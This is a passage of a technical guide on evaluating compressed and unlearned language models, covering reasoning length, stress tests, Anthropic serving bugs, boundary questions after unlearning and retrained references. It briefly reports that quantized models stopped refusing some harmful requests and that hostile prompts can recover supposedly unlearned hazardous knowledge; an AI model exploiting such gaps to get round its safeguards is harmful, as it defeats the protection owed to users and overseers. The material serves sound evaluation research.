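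Other attempts to shorten the reasoning did lower accuracy. Lian and colleagues added instructions such as "use as few tokens as possible" to the prompts of Qwen3-4B, quantized to three bits with GPTQ. On MBPP, three such instructions cut the average length from 9,704 tokens to between 6,710 and 7,494, and accuracy fell from 88% to between 77% and 83%. At four bits, though, one of the instructions cut the average from 5,380 tokens to 4,496, slightly below the original model's 4,692, and accuracy stayed at 90%.

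The paper gives no results for the original model with these instructions, so we can't conclude that the 3-bit model needed its extra text and the 4-bit model didn't. The original might have lost just as much accuracy, since telling any reasoning model to be brief can remove useful steps. Also, with only 100 exercises, a five-point drop is just five answers.

The pruning study does have such a control. Jing and colleagues trained both the pruned and the unpruned model to prefer short correct solutions. On GSM8K, this shortened the pruned model's reasoning by 65% and lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 64% and 3.0 points for the unpruned model. If the pruned model's accuracy had depended heavily on its longer reasoning, it should have fallen much more than the unpruned model's. But the pruned model still wrote about twice as much after the training (277 tokens against 141), so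 it may have needed some of the extra length. The training may also have repaired some of the damage, since it changed the weights and the pruned model's AIME scores rose by about four points.

Overall, the evidence suggests that much of the extra text is waste. Nobody has yet shown that a compressed model kept its score because it reasoned for longer.

### How to tell the two apart

One way to test whether longer reasoning is a sign of compensation is to find where the right answer first appears. Suppose the reference model first writes it after 600 tokens and stops at 1,000. If the changed model first writes it after 1,300 tokens and stops at 1,700, it needed more reasoning to reach the answer, as we would expect if it were compensating. If it also writes the answer after 600 tokens but continues to 1,700, the extra text can't have helped it find the answer.

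This works best for answers that are unlikely to appear by accident, because a small whole number may turn up in the working for unrelated reasons. Text after the first right answer isn't necessarily wasted, since it can catch an error that would otherwise have changed the result.

A stronger test is to take the extra text away from both models, for example by capping the reasoning budget, and see which model's score drops more. Liu and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning in this way and found that longer reasoning generally helped the quantized models, but less than it helped the originals. This doesn't show that quantized models need more reasoning than the originals to reach the same score.

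Longer reasoning can also have causes outside the model, which the evaluator has to rule out. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) reports that compressing the text in the prompt tended to make models reason for longer, even with no change to the weights. The paper suggests that compression may have made the evidence harder to use. If the changed model runs in a system that also shortens documents or old messages, that shortening alone may lengthen its reasoning.

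Longer reasoning is also an unreliable sign of some kinds of damage. It can help a model with a calculation, but it can't restore a fact that quantization has destroyed. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a question that gpt-oss-20b declined to answer after brief reasoning because it was unsure. When it reasoned for longer, it became more confident and gave a wrong answer. On factual questions, more tokens may therefore lead to more confident mistakes, and a model that has lost the fact may also give a short wrong answer.

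### Two cases from Anthropic

Anthropic has twice published accounts of problems that users noticed before its evaluations detected them. Both involved faults in serving or product code, and the model's weights had not changed. Evaluators can still learn from the accounts what the symptoms were and which measurements might have detected the problems.

The first was in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output on some machines, and the third was a compiler bug that affected a smaller model for almost two weeks.

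Part of the explanation that Willison quotes is that Claude recovers from isolated mistakes. This could hide such faults because tests of programming assistants typically check only whether the finished code works. If the model makes an error and then fixes it, the test still records a success. Counting the corrections might have revealed the fault earlier, but this is speculation because Anthropic hasn't published such counts. The evaluations probably missed the decline for other reasons too. Faults that affect a minority of requests are easy to miss in an average, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

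The second case, in spring 2026, concerned Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. It normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation for use in later steps. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session.

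Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, and some complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which ordinary tests rarely include, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

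Users probably reached their usage limits faster because the system was reprocessing old text, not because the model was making extra effort. Anthropic normally stores the text of a conversation so that it doesn't have to process it again at each turn. Deleting the reasoning changed that text and made the stored copy unusable, which the company believes caused the faster usage. The model's repetition is better evidence that it was redoing work, since it no longer had its own reasons for what it had done.

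The separate April instruction that caused the 3% drop limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found the problem by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests. The token count fell, as the company intended, so anyone who watched only for longer output would have thought the change was working.

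Anthropic had also lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort from high to medium in March, after its tests showed only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users found the assistant less intelligent, and the company reversed the change about a month later. An evaluator who compares token counts therefore has to check that both models ran at the same effort setting, and should take an unexpected drop in tokens as seriously as a rise.

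### What to log

For each test item, and for both the reference and the changed model, it is worth recording:

- the number of reasoning tokens, reported as a median and a geometric mean ratio as well as an average, with a separate figure for items that both models got right
- whether the answer finished, hit the token limit or fell into a loop
- how far into the reasoning the right answer first appeared, and whether the model later abandoned it
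- the share of reasoning steps that nearly repeat an earlier step
- tool calls, retries and corrected mistakes, including in tasks that ended in success
- running time and cost, with text that the system had to reprocess counted separately from text that the model wrote
- the temperature, effort setting, token limit and exact prompt
- the same figures from the rerun of the reference model that measures the noise floor

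## Tests that take away the means of compensation

A stress test checks whether a changed model's performance depends on the extra help or effort it uses. The evaluator names the suspected means of compensation, removes it from both the changed model and a reference model, and checks whether the changed model's performance drops more. Stroke researchers used a similar test when they gave patients and healthy people a second task.

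In this invented example, the two models score almost the same on the ordinary test.

| | Ordinary test | Under stress | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 94% | 85% | 9 | 1.02 |
| Changed model | 93% | 62% | 31 | 2.10 |
| Extra loss | | | 22 | 1.08 |

Percentage points distort comparisons between scores near 100. A model that slips from 99% to 98% makes twice as many errors, while one that slips from 51% to 50% makes hardly any more. The last column therefore uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the right answers divided by the wrong ones:

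$$\ln\frac{94}{6}-\ln\frac{85}{15}\approx 1.02, \qquad \ln\frac{93}{7}-\ln\frac{62}{38}\approx 2.10 .$$

The excess is 1.08. The stress multiplied the reference's odds of a wrong answer by 2.8 and the changed model's by 8.1.

The choice of scale can greatly change how large the extra loss looks. *D-Quant* (2026) reports how well Qwen3-8B finds information in long texts, with and without a method that stores its working memory of the text in about two bits per number. As the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the original's score fell from 94.7% to 72.1% and the compressed version's from 84.2% to 33.8%. The compressed version therefore lost 28 points more than the original, a larger difference than in the invented example, but only 0.42 more in log-odds. It was already 1.20 behind in log-odds on the short texts, so an ordinary test would have caught most of this damage.

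A stress test also needs more questions than a simple comparison, because it combines the errors of four scores. If we treat the four scores in the example as independent, the 95% interval for the excess runs from −0.24 to 2.40 with 100 questions and from 0.49 to 1.67 with 500. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows this interval.

### Where to look first

Nobody can stress every ability, but *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, EMNLP 2026) is a reasonable guide to what compression tends to damage. The study compared seven compression methods on over 40 datasets. The table shows the percentage of its original score that Llama-3.1-8B kept under four of them. In the last method in the table, developers cut the model to half its size and then trained it to imitate the original.

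| Method | Knowledge | Other languages and bias | Multi-step reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights pruned | 85.5 | 73.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
| Minitron-Width | 95.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 44.7 |

Factual recall held up best, so an evaluator with little time should start with multi-step reasoning, then test other languages and instruction following. But the knowledge tests were all multiple-choice, while two of the three reasoning tests required a written solution, so some of the gap may come from the format. The small models in *Saying, Not Knowing* did lose knowledge when they had to write definitions. The instruction column comes from a single benchmark, on which even the original model scored only 28.3%.

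The order also varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B kept 99.1% of its reasoning score under GPTQ but 91.1% of its instruction score. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 76 quantized configurations, likewise found that the loss depends on model size, method and task as well as the number of bits.

Safety needs to be tested separately from performance. Across 17 combinations of method and model, von Rad and colleagues found no relation between how much performance a model kept and how much of its safety score it kept (a rank correlation of −0.04). After unlearning, the first place to look for damage is the model's answers to boundary questions, which are harmless questions close to the removed subject.

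### Capping the reasoning

If a changed model compensates by reasoning for longer, it should get fewer questions right when its reasoning is limited to the reference model's length. The limit for each question has to come from a separate run of the reference, because the reference could never exceed a limit taken from the run being scored. With a separate run, about half of the reference's answers will exceed the limit by chance, so the reference can serve as a control for the effect of the limit itself.

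A test that limits a model's reasoning has to enforce the limit in software, because the model may not follow a limit given in the prompt. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. After stopping the reasoning, the software also has to make the model answer. Otherwise the test counts every unfinished answer as wrong, and an evaluator can't tell whether the model needed more tokens or couldn't solve the problem.

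*ThinkBit* (2026) reports MATH-500 scores for Qwen3-1.7B at full precision and in Q2_K, a common format of roughly two bits.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000, no forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74.2% | 82.4% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Q2_K | 41.4% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 27.8% |

Going from the longest limit to the shortest lowered the original model's score by 16 points but raised the quantized model's by almost 14, because the quantized model's long reasoning had mostly kept it from finishing. This is the opposite of what we would expect from compensation, but the quantized model was so badly damaged that nobody would have thought it intact. The 3-bit Qwen3-4B would be a more informative model to test, because it wrote more than twice as much on GSM8K and almost kept its score.

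The penalty that Lotfi and colleagues put on hesitation words is another way to take reasoning away, and they applied it to the original models too. The 14-billion-parameter original gained 3.4 points on average over five benchmarks, while three heavily quantized versions changed by +2.0, +0.6 and −0.2. We would expect this pattern if the quantized versions needed the extra words more. But at 1.5 billion parameters, one 3-bit version gained 6.2 points and the original gained only 2.1. Differences of this size mean little, because each score is the best over several penalty strengths.

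Length caps easily raise false alarms, because they lower wordy models' scores whether or not the models need the words. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped six unmodified models and found that the ones that normally wrote the most tended to lose the most accuracy, largely regardless of their accuracy without a cap. An evaluator who sees an extra loss should therefore check whether the right answer had usually appeared before the cap.

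Results under very tight token caps are hard to interpret. In *Settle* (2026), a limit of 2,560 tokens lowered the score of even an unmodified Qwen3-4B from about 95% to 81%. With 1,024 tokens, the model in the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) scored 61.6% on an exam with pictures, worse than the 68.9% it got without reasoning. It also helps to have a separate score for the questions that both models get right without a cap, because a cap mostly cuts off answers that would have been wrong anyway. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, wrong answers took 2.4 to 2.6 times as many tokens as right ones.

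### Removing tools, retrieval and retries

Switching off outside help shows what the model can do alone. The best evidence that such help can hide damage is still Song and colleagues' experiment with retrieved evidence.

Developers often don't compare the original and altered models without the tools that could compensate for damage. *Measurement-Driven Sub-Network Selection for On-Premise Retrieval-Augmented Factory Agents* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter factory assistant that retrieves information from documents. With the same retrieval system, pruning lowered the judged quality of its answers by 13.7%, and further training reduced the loss to 4.6%. These figures are appropriate for someone who will always run the assistant with retrieval, but they don't show how much the documents compensated for the damage. Measuring that would require testing the original and pruned models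 without retrieval.

Averaging over repeated passes can also keep a score up. *Bits or permutations?* tested small models on multiple-choice questions, once with the options in a single order and once averaging over four orders. At four bits, averaging added 12.6 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 4.9 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, gains as large as at any other precision. A single pass is the fairer test if that is how people will use the model.

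Removing help makes an undamaged model look damaged when the question can't be answered without that help, such as a question about a private document. Keeping only questions that the reference can answer unaided prevents this. Removing help can also mislead after fine-tuning, because a model that has learned to search before answering may refuse to answer from memory even though it could still answer correctly. A prompt that explicitly asks for an answer from memory reduces this problem.

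### Adding a second task

A second task uses up a patient's general supply of attention, but it isn't obvious that a language model has such a supply. The model does a fixed amount of computation per token, although its attention heads have more text to select from when there are two tasks.

A second task can lower the scores of unmodified models. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters a reasoning problem and a second task together. When the models also had to count keywords, their average on mathematics problems fell from 88.3% to 82.2%. Remembering three words made no difference to their mathematics average, but it lowered their average on analogies from 45.0% to 38.5%.

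Nobody seems to have published a test that applies this part of the clinical method to a compressed or fine-tuned model, but *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) offers a good design for one. Models had to solve one problem and count a sequence in the same prompt, and the researchers graded the two answers separately. Separate grading matters because a changed model may forget one of the tasks, which is a failure to follow instructions and not a sign of overload. The researchers also used control prompts of the same length that demanded little. With these, the models could still count to between 90% and 103% of their usual limit, so a longer prompt alone didn't explain the larger drops.

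The closest experiment on changed models uses interference. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) adapted a test from *Unable to Forget* (2025) in which a prompt keeps updating a fact, such as someone's favourite colour, and then asks for the latest value. Qwen2.5-7B scored at least 96% with up to 32 updates, whether at 16, 8 or 4 bits. With 64 updates, it scored 81.0% at 16 bits and 68.3% at 4 bits. Of the 300 paired trials at 64 updates, 40 were right at 16 bits but wrong at 4 bits, and 2 were the reverse. Averaged over the whole experiment, the scores were 97.6% at 16 bits and 96.5% at 4 bits, a difference small enough to overlook.

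They also included a control that serves the same purpose as a patient's unaffected side. When the values were numbers, such as prices and temperatures, the 4-bit models' relative disadvantage didn't grow with the number of updates, and if anything shrank. A general inability to cope with busy prompts should have hurt performance on both kinds of value.

The Qwen figures overstate the effect because they come from the number of updates that left the most room for a difference. Across all three models and all word tests, each doubling of the updates increased the 4-bit disadvantage by 0.046 in log-odds, or about 0.28 between 1 and 64 updates. The study covers only one family of quantization methods. It also does not show compensation, because a ceiling effect could have hidden Qwen's loss in the trials with few updates.

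### Long inputs

A short prompt makes a model's task easier by leaving out everything irrelevant. Long inputs remove that help, and are the stress test researchers have used most often on quantized models.

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models, quantized in five ways, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The 8-bit versions lost very little. The 4-bit versions lost more as the input grew, and with the worst method, BNB-nf4, the average drop reached 23 points at the longest length. The effect also varied widely between models. With BNB-nf4, Llama-3.1-70B's score on a multilingual retrieval test fell by 59 points, while Qwen2.5-72B's rose by 0.6.

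Other studies mostly found the same, with exceptions. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024) reports larger losses on long texts when either the weights alone or the working memory alone had fewer bits, but not when the weights and intermediate results both did. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) put up to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before harmful requests. With its working memory stored in four bits, Mistral-7B stopped refusing between 1.5% and 13.8% of the requests it had refused before quantization. Without the added text, it stopped refusing 15.2%, so length didn't make this loss worse.

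A drop in score is hard to attribute when a model has been changed in more than one way. In *CAGE* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.3 on a set of long-input tests. After fine-tuning and 4-bit quantization, it scored between 41.5 and 73.2, depending on the method. Without a score for the fine-tuned model at full precision, we can't tell how much of that loss came from the fine-tuning.

Longer inputs also lower the performance of unmodified models, so the reference model has to take the same test. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median loss of 10.4 points across 26 models when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. According to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), performance falls even when a model can find all the information it needs.

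When a model's working memory is compressed, a longer input means more compressed numbers, so lengthening the input adds damage as well as taking help away. The extra loss in *D-Quant* may come from this added damage. If so, it still matters to anyone who uses the model on long documents, but it isn't evidence that the model was compensating on short ones.

### Unfamiliar wording, changed rules and other languages

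A model may pass a familiar test partly by recognising the type of question. An evaluator can block this by rewording the questions, or by changing a rule so that the usual answer is wrong, for example by asking for sums in base nine. A model that has kept the method should adapt about as well as the reference does.

Von Rad and colleagues measured something close to the first of these, using noisy text and material unlike the training data. The quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B kept 97 to 99% of the original model's score, and the pruned versions kept 73 to 93%. So rewording is probably more useful for testing pruned models than mildly quantized ones, though these results don't cover changed rules.

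A new version of a question may be harder in some other way. When Gupta, Liu and Zou mixed up the statements of several mathematics problems, their unmodified models' score fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, even though each problem still had the same answer. Evaluators should also have people check that the altered questions are clear.

Most models have had the most practice in English, and testing them in other languages takes away that advantage. Under GPTQ quantization, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the English MMLU exam stayed at 61.4%, while its average on a related exam in 14 languages fell from 56.0% to 49.3%. The exams don't use the same questions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Mekala and colleagues found that, on long inputs, quantization could reduce accuracy up to five times as much in other languages as in English.

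English isn't always the least affected language, however. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that quantization changed safety and question-answering bias scores less in English than in other languages, but that English scores varied more than French ones on a test that compares how likely a model finds stereotyped sentences. Poor translations can also cause false alarms, since a slightly weakened model may have more trouble with an awkward sentence. A loss in Swahili doesn't show that the model was compensating in English, because the model may just have been weaker in Swahili to begin with.

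### Open answers instead of multiple choice

A list of options lets a model recognise an answer it could not have produced. Asking the question without options removes that help, and Song and colleagues found in their pruning experiments that the results can be very different. A later claim about bias in quantized models drew attention to the same problem.

Ferrara wrote in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Tech Policy Press, August 2026) that quantized models still refused harmful requests and picked the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, but roughly one in four of their open-ended answers contained stereotypes. Ferrara concluded that a model can pass every check and still reach users "measurably more biased".

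That conclusion needs the unquantized model's rate, which is missing from the underlying paper, Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*. These are its results for Qwen3.6-27B:

| | 16-bit original | "4-bit" | "2-bit" | "1-bit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Picks the unbiased option | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Stereotype in an open answer | not run | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |

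A stress test needs scores for two models under two conditions, and here one of the four scores is missing. The one-in-four figure shows that multiple-choice checks miss a lot of bias, but not that quantization caused the bias. There is some reason to think quantization mostly didn't cause it. In a smaller comparison of five other model families, the same judge (Claude Sonnet 5) found stereotypes in 20 to 30% of answers, with no clear change between 8 and 2 bits. Since 8-bit models usually behave much like their originals, the originals may well have similar rates.

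A second set of open questions gives better evidence of change because the rise between two versions of the same model is large. The share of biased answers from Qwen3.6-27B rose from 13.5% at "4-bit" to 23.0% at "2-bit", with about 960 answers at each level. With a different judge, it rose from 3.5% to 21.9%. The original model's rate is missing here too.

The judges are the main source of false alarms. On the first set of questions, the rate of stereotypes rose with compression under one judge's ratings but stayed almost flat under the other's. When Ferrara had 48 supposedly stereotyped answers from the 1-bit model graded for severity, 10 contained no biased claim. An evaluator should use the same judge for both models, hide which model gave each answer, and have people check a sample.

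The multiple-choice check sometimes detects the damage. In *UNICOMP*, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on BBQ, the same bias test, fell from 79.2% to 56.8% under an 8-bit method, so both formats are worth running.

### Any model fails if pushed hard enough

Every model fails under enough stress, so a drop in score doesn't by itself show damage. The reference model has to be tested too, to see how much more the other model loses. A test that is too hard for both can't measure this difference. In one of Mekala's tests, which asked about whole novels, the unquantized models scored around 30% when guessing would have given 25%, so quantization had almost no room to lower the score. A better test uses several levels of stress to find one at which the reference gets somewhat worse but still does well.

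A harder version of the objection is that the changed model may just be slightly weaker, and that slightly weaker models fall further under stress even if they aren't compensating for anything. Using log-odds partly addresses this, because the excess is zero if the change lowers a model's scores by the same amount in log-odds on easy and hard tests. But real tests mix easy and hard questions, so an ordinary weakness won't necessarily lower the log-odds equally on both.

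The evaluator can test this by adding a third model, unmodified but a little weaker than the reference, such as a smaller one from the same family. In the invented example, it should score about 93% on the ordinary test. If it also drops to around 62% under stress, the changed model's result is only what we would expect from a slightly weaker model. If it drops only to 83%, the changed model has a more specific problem. Blini and colleagues' group with mild cognitive impairment served the same purpose.

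## Checking a model after unlearning

Unlike pruning and quantization, unlearning is meant to make the model lose knowledge, usually because of privacy law, a copyright dispute or the danger of misuse. An evaluator therefore must check both whether the chosen knowledge is gone and whether everything else is still there.

The usual test has two sets of questions. The *forget set* covers the knowledge to remove, and the model should score about as well on it as it would by guessing, which is about 25% on questions with four options. The *retain set* covers knowledge to keep, and the model's score on it should hold steady. In WMDP, a widely used benchmark, the forget set covers hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and the retain set is MMLU, a broad exam.

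Many unlearning methods train the model a little further instead of deleting anything directly. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the model less likely to produce the chosen text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does this more gently, by easing off on text that has already become unlikely. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity towards random values on text about the chosen subject, and keeps that activity close to the original model's on other text.

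A model that passes both halves of the test may still have lost harmless knowledge that the retain set hardly covers, or it may have kept the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove.

### Damage close to the removed subject

If 2% of the questions in the retain set are about subjects close to the removed knowledge, a 50-point drop on those questions lowers the average by only one point.

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026), Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya looked for such damage with harmless boundary questions on those subjects. The table gives their biology results for Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, before and after unlearning by five methods.

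| | Forget set | MMLU | MMLU biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 28% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 42.3% | 37.4% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 67% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 52.7% | 57.7% | 36% |

The RMU version does well on the usual test, with a forget score close to guessing and an MMLU score only 1.1 points lower, but it lost 51 points on the boundary questions. Even the biology part of MMLU fell by less than three points, which is about what we would expect if 6% of its questions were as close to the removed subject as the boundary questions are. The other four methods lowered the MMLU score by 6 to 16 points, so an ordinary retain set would have given some warning of the damage they did.

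The boundary questions have weaknesses. There are only 100 per subject, so the 95% interval around RMU's 47% runs from about 37% to 57%. That is too wide to rank similar methods, but narrow enough to confirm a fall of 51 points. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions. A human expert checked the ones on cybersecurity, but only language models checked the ones on biology.

The original models' scores are also suspiciously high. Zephyr and a Llama model got 98% and 100% of the biology boundary questions right, but only 66% and 69% of the forget set, which the boundary questions were supposed to match in difficulty. Perhaps the boundary questions are easy, or their wording reveals the answers. They could also have been selected because models answered them correctly, although the paper doesn't describe such a step. Almost any change to the model would then lower the score, but usually only slightly. In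 the quantization experiments by Dutta and colleagues, a harsh 4-bit method changed only 5% of Llama2-70B's right answers, so selection is unlikely to explain most of a 51-point fall.

A model can get a boundary question wrong and still have the knowledge. When Diamant and colleagues put other boundary questions and their answers in the prompt, the ELM version's score rose from 28% to 93%, so it evidently still had most of its knowledge. The other four versions all scored exactly 25% with the same kind of prompt, which suggests that each was choosing the same letter every time. An evaluator should count how often the model picks each letter, because the score of a model that always answers "A" doesn't measure what it knows.

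Whatever the cause, this is dilution rather than compensation, because nothing in the RMU model makes up for the lost boundary answers. A student who asks it a harmless question about microbiology may well get a wrong answer.

### Finding the damage before it happens

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes a simple way to create boundary questions. Evaluators take keywords from the forget set and have a language model write harmless questions about them. If a forbidden text uses the word "mix", for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. The original and unlearned models then answer the same questions.

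Damage also tends to be smaller on material less related to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the most damage on retained examples whose internal representations are closest to the forget set. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured this pattern with 100 forget sets, each made of 50 Wikipedia passages on one of ten topics. After gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 9.3 points on questions about the forgotten passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same topic, and 2.9 points on other topics. The last two figures are so close that most of the loss on the same topic could be general damage. The difference was clearer in perplexity, which rose about fivefold on the forgotten passages, 3.5-fold on the same topic and 2.3-fold on other topics.

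Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before unlearning. They trained simple statistical models on features of the texts, such as their length and how far apart the forget passages and test passages were in meaning, and tested them on topics left out of training. The paper is inconsistent about how well this worked. For one unlearning method, it gives rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of 0.86 to 0.90 across both language models, but a separate comparison gives 0.59 for Llama. They also didn't test RMU, the method whose damage was best hidden in Diamant's experiment.

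Even a correlation of 0.59 would help an evaluator decide where to look first. Training such a predictor takes many earlier unlearning runs, which few evaluators have. But the distance between the two sets of texts, used alone, gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.60. An evaluator without earlier runs could rank neighbouring subjects by that distance and write boundary questions on the closest ones.

### The retrained reference

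Comparing an unlearned model with the original shows only how much it changed. The best way to tell how much it should have changed is to compare it with a *retrained reference*, a model trained from scratch in the same way on the same data, minus the data to be forgotten.

A reference model retrained without the forget set may still answer some questions about it correctly, by guessing or because it learned the same facts from other texts. If the reference scores 40%, an unlearned model that also scores 40% may have forgotten as much as it should. An unlearned model that scores 60% probably retains some of the removed knowledge. One that scores 25% has either lost more than it learned from the forget set or retains knowledge that its answers don't reveal.

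The retrained reference can also reveal damage to knowledge that the model should have kept. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) removed one class from a ten-class image classifier. On the 2% of remaining pictures that most resembled the removed class, the original got 58% right, a version unlearned by training on random labels got 62%, and the retrained reference got 81%. The original probably often mistook these pictures for the removed class, and removing that class prevents the mistake. This gain hid the damage to the unlearned version when it was compared only with the original.

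For some purposes, though, the original model is a better standard than a retrained one. Ha and colleagues point out that many developers want a model to stop showing a harmful ability, whatever data it came from. A retrained reference might keep the ability because other texts teach it too. It might also do worse than the original on boundary questions, since the removed texts may have taught some harmless biology. A developer who wants to keep that harmless knowledge should compare the unlearned model's boundary scores with the original's.

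The main obstacle is cost. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters, and Diamant and colleagues write that one large training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Avoiding that expense is one of the main reasons to use unlearning. One retrained model also may not be enough, because models trained on the same data from different random starting points differ.

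Researchers often avoid this problem by using invented facts. In the TOFU benchmark, a model learns about fictional authors through fine-tuning and then has to forget some of them. To make the retrained reference, researchers only need to repeat the fine-tuning without those authors. But *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, unlearning removed knowledge from the original training more slowly than knowledge added by fine-tuning. A method that works on TOFU may therefore do worse on facts the model learned in its original training.

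### Answers that change while the fact remains

Compensation is useful when someone wants a damaged model to keep working, but it can defeat the purpose of unlearning, because a model that loses one way of producing an answer may still have another.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example from TOFU in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. They asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model which language the fictional author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. The original model answered that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." ROUGE-L, which measures how far two texts share the same words in the same order, fell from 1.00 to 0.20. An automatic test would count that as successful forgetting, although the answer still gives the fact.

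This can happen because the probabilities of all answers add up to 100%. In an invented example, a model gives the original wording with 90% probability, a paraphrase with 6% and all other answers with 4%. Unlearning cuts the original wording to 5%. If the paraphrase and the other answers keep their 6-to-4 ratio, the paraphrase rises to $0.95 \times 0.6 = 57\%$. The probability of the original wording has fallen by 85 percentage points, but the model still gives the fact 62% of the time.

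One answer is weak evidence, because a model that had never heard of this author might still guess English. Li and colleagues therefore compared the NPO model's answers with those of a retrained reference model across the forget set. Another language model rated the NPO model's answers considerably closer in meaning to the original answers than the reference model's were. Li and colleagues also tracked probabilities during unlearning and found that the most likely alternative answers gained probability as the target answers lost it.

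A low ROUGE-L score can also come from a broken model. After gradient ascent, the same Llama model answered a question about another author's parents by repeating the word "always", which scored zero. Evaluators should read a sample of the answers and check each one for the fact as well as the wording.

### Knowledge stored in more than one place

A model can also learn the same thing from several texts. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning one of these texts may leave much of the knowledge in place, and that tests using only that text will not detect it.

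They created 18 unlearned models by combining three language models, three forget sets (a fantasy novel, toxic comments and texts on biological hazards) and two methods, NPO and RMU. For each pair of language model and forget set, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the forgotten text and used it to help write new sentences. They kept the sentences that fine-tuning had made more likely and that were far from the original text in the model's internal representations. They then applied seven common measures of forgetting to both the original text and the new sentences.

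The two results differed by more than half a standard deviation in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%). The new sentences appeared less forgotten than the original text in 68 of these and more forgotten in 9. The pattern was strongest for the novel, where the new sentences appeared less forgotten in 38 of the 42 comparisons.

These results are a good reason to distrust a test that uses only the forgotten text, but they don't show that the knowledge was stored twice. Jia and colleagues start from that idea without measuring it. Their selection also favoured fluent sentences, which a model that had never read the novel might also find likely. Without a retrained reference model, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from leftover knowledge and how much from ordinary skill at writing fantasy.

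An earlier experiment in the paper has the same problem. The researchers trained a model on several novels and their fan fiction, then made it unlearn one of the novels. By one measure, the model forgot fan-fiction sentences less the further they were from the novel's text. But the training data also included the fan fiction, so even a reference model retrained without the novel would learn some of its story. To remove the story, a developer would have to include the fan fiction in the forget set too.

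Hostile prompts can sometimes recover knowledge that an unlearned model no longer shows when asked directly, so a low forget-set score alone doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Another way to look for leftover knowledge is to train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten material and see how quickly it relearns. If it learns much faster than a model that never had the knowledge, some of that knowledge probably remained.

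Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, did this with image classifiers, which can be retrained many times with little compute. They retrained ten reference models without one class of picture, and applied seven unlearning methods to a model that had learned that class. Several unlearned models scored 0% on the removed class and 97 to 99% on the others, as a retrained reference would.

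However, their internal representations differed from those of the retrained references. On a scale from 0 to 1, the references' representations of the removed class had an average similarity of about 0.80 to one another. A model unlearned with a method called SSD scored 0.60 against them, hardly more than the original model's 0.58. The researchers then trained some of the models on five pictures of the removed class until the models recognised at least 90% of new pictures of that class. An epoch is one pass through the training pictures.

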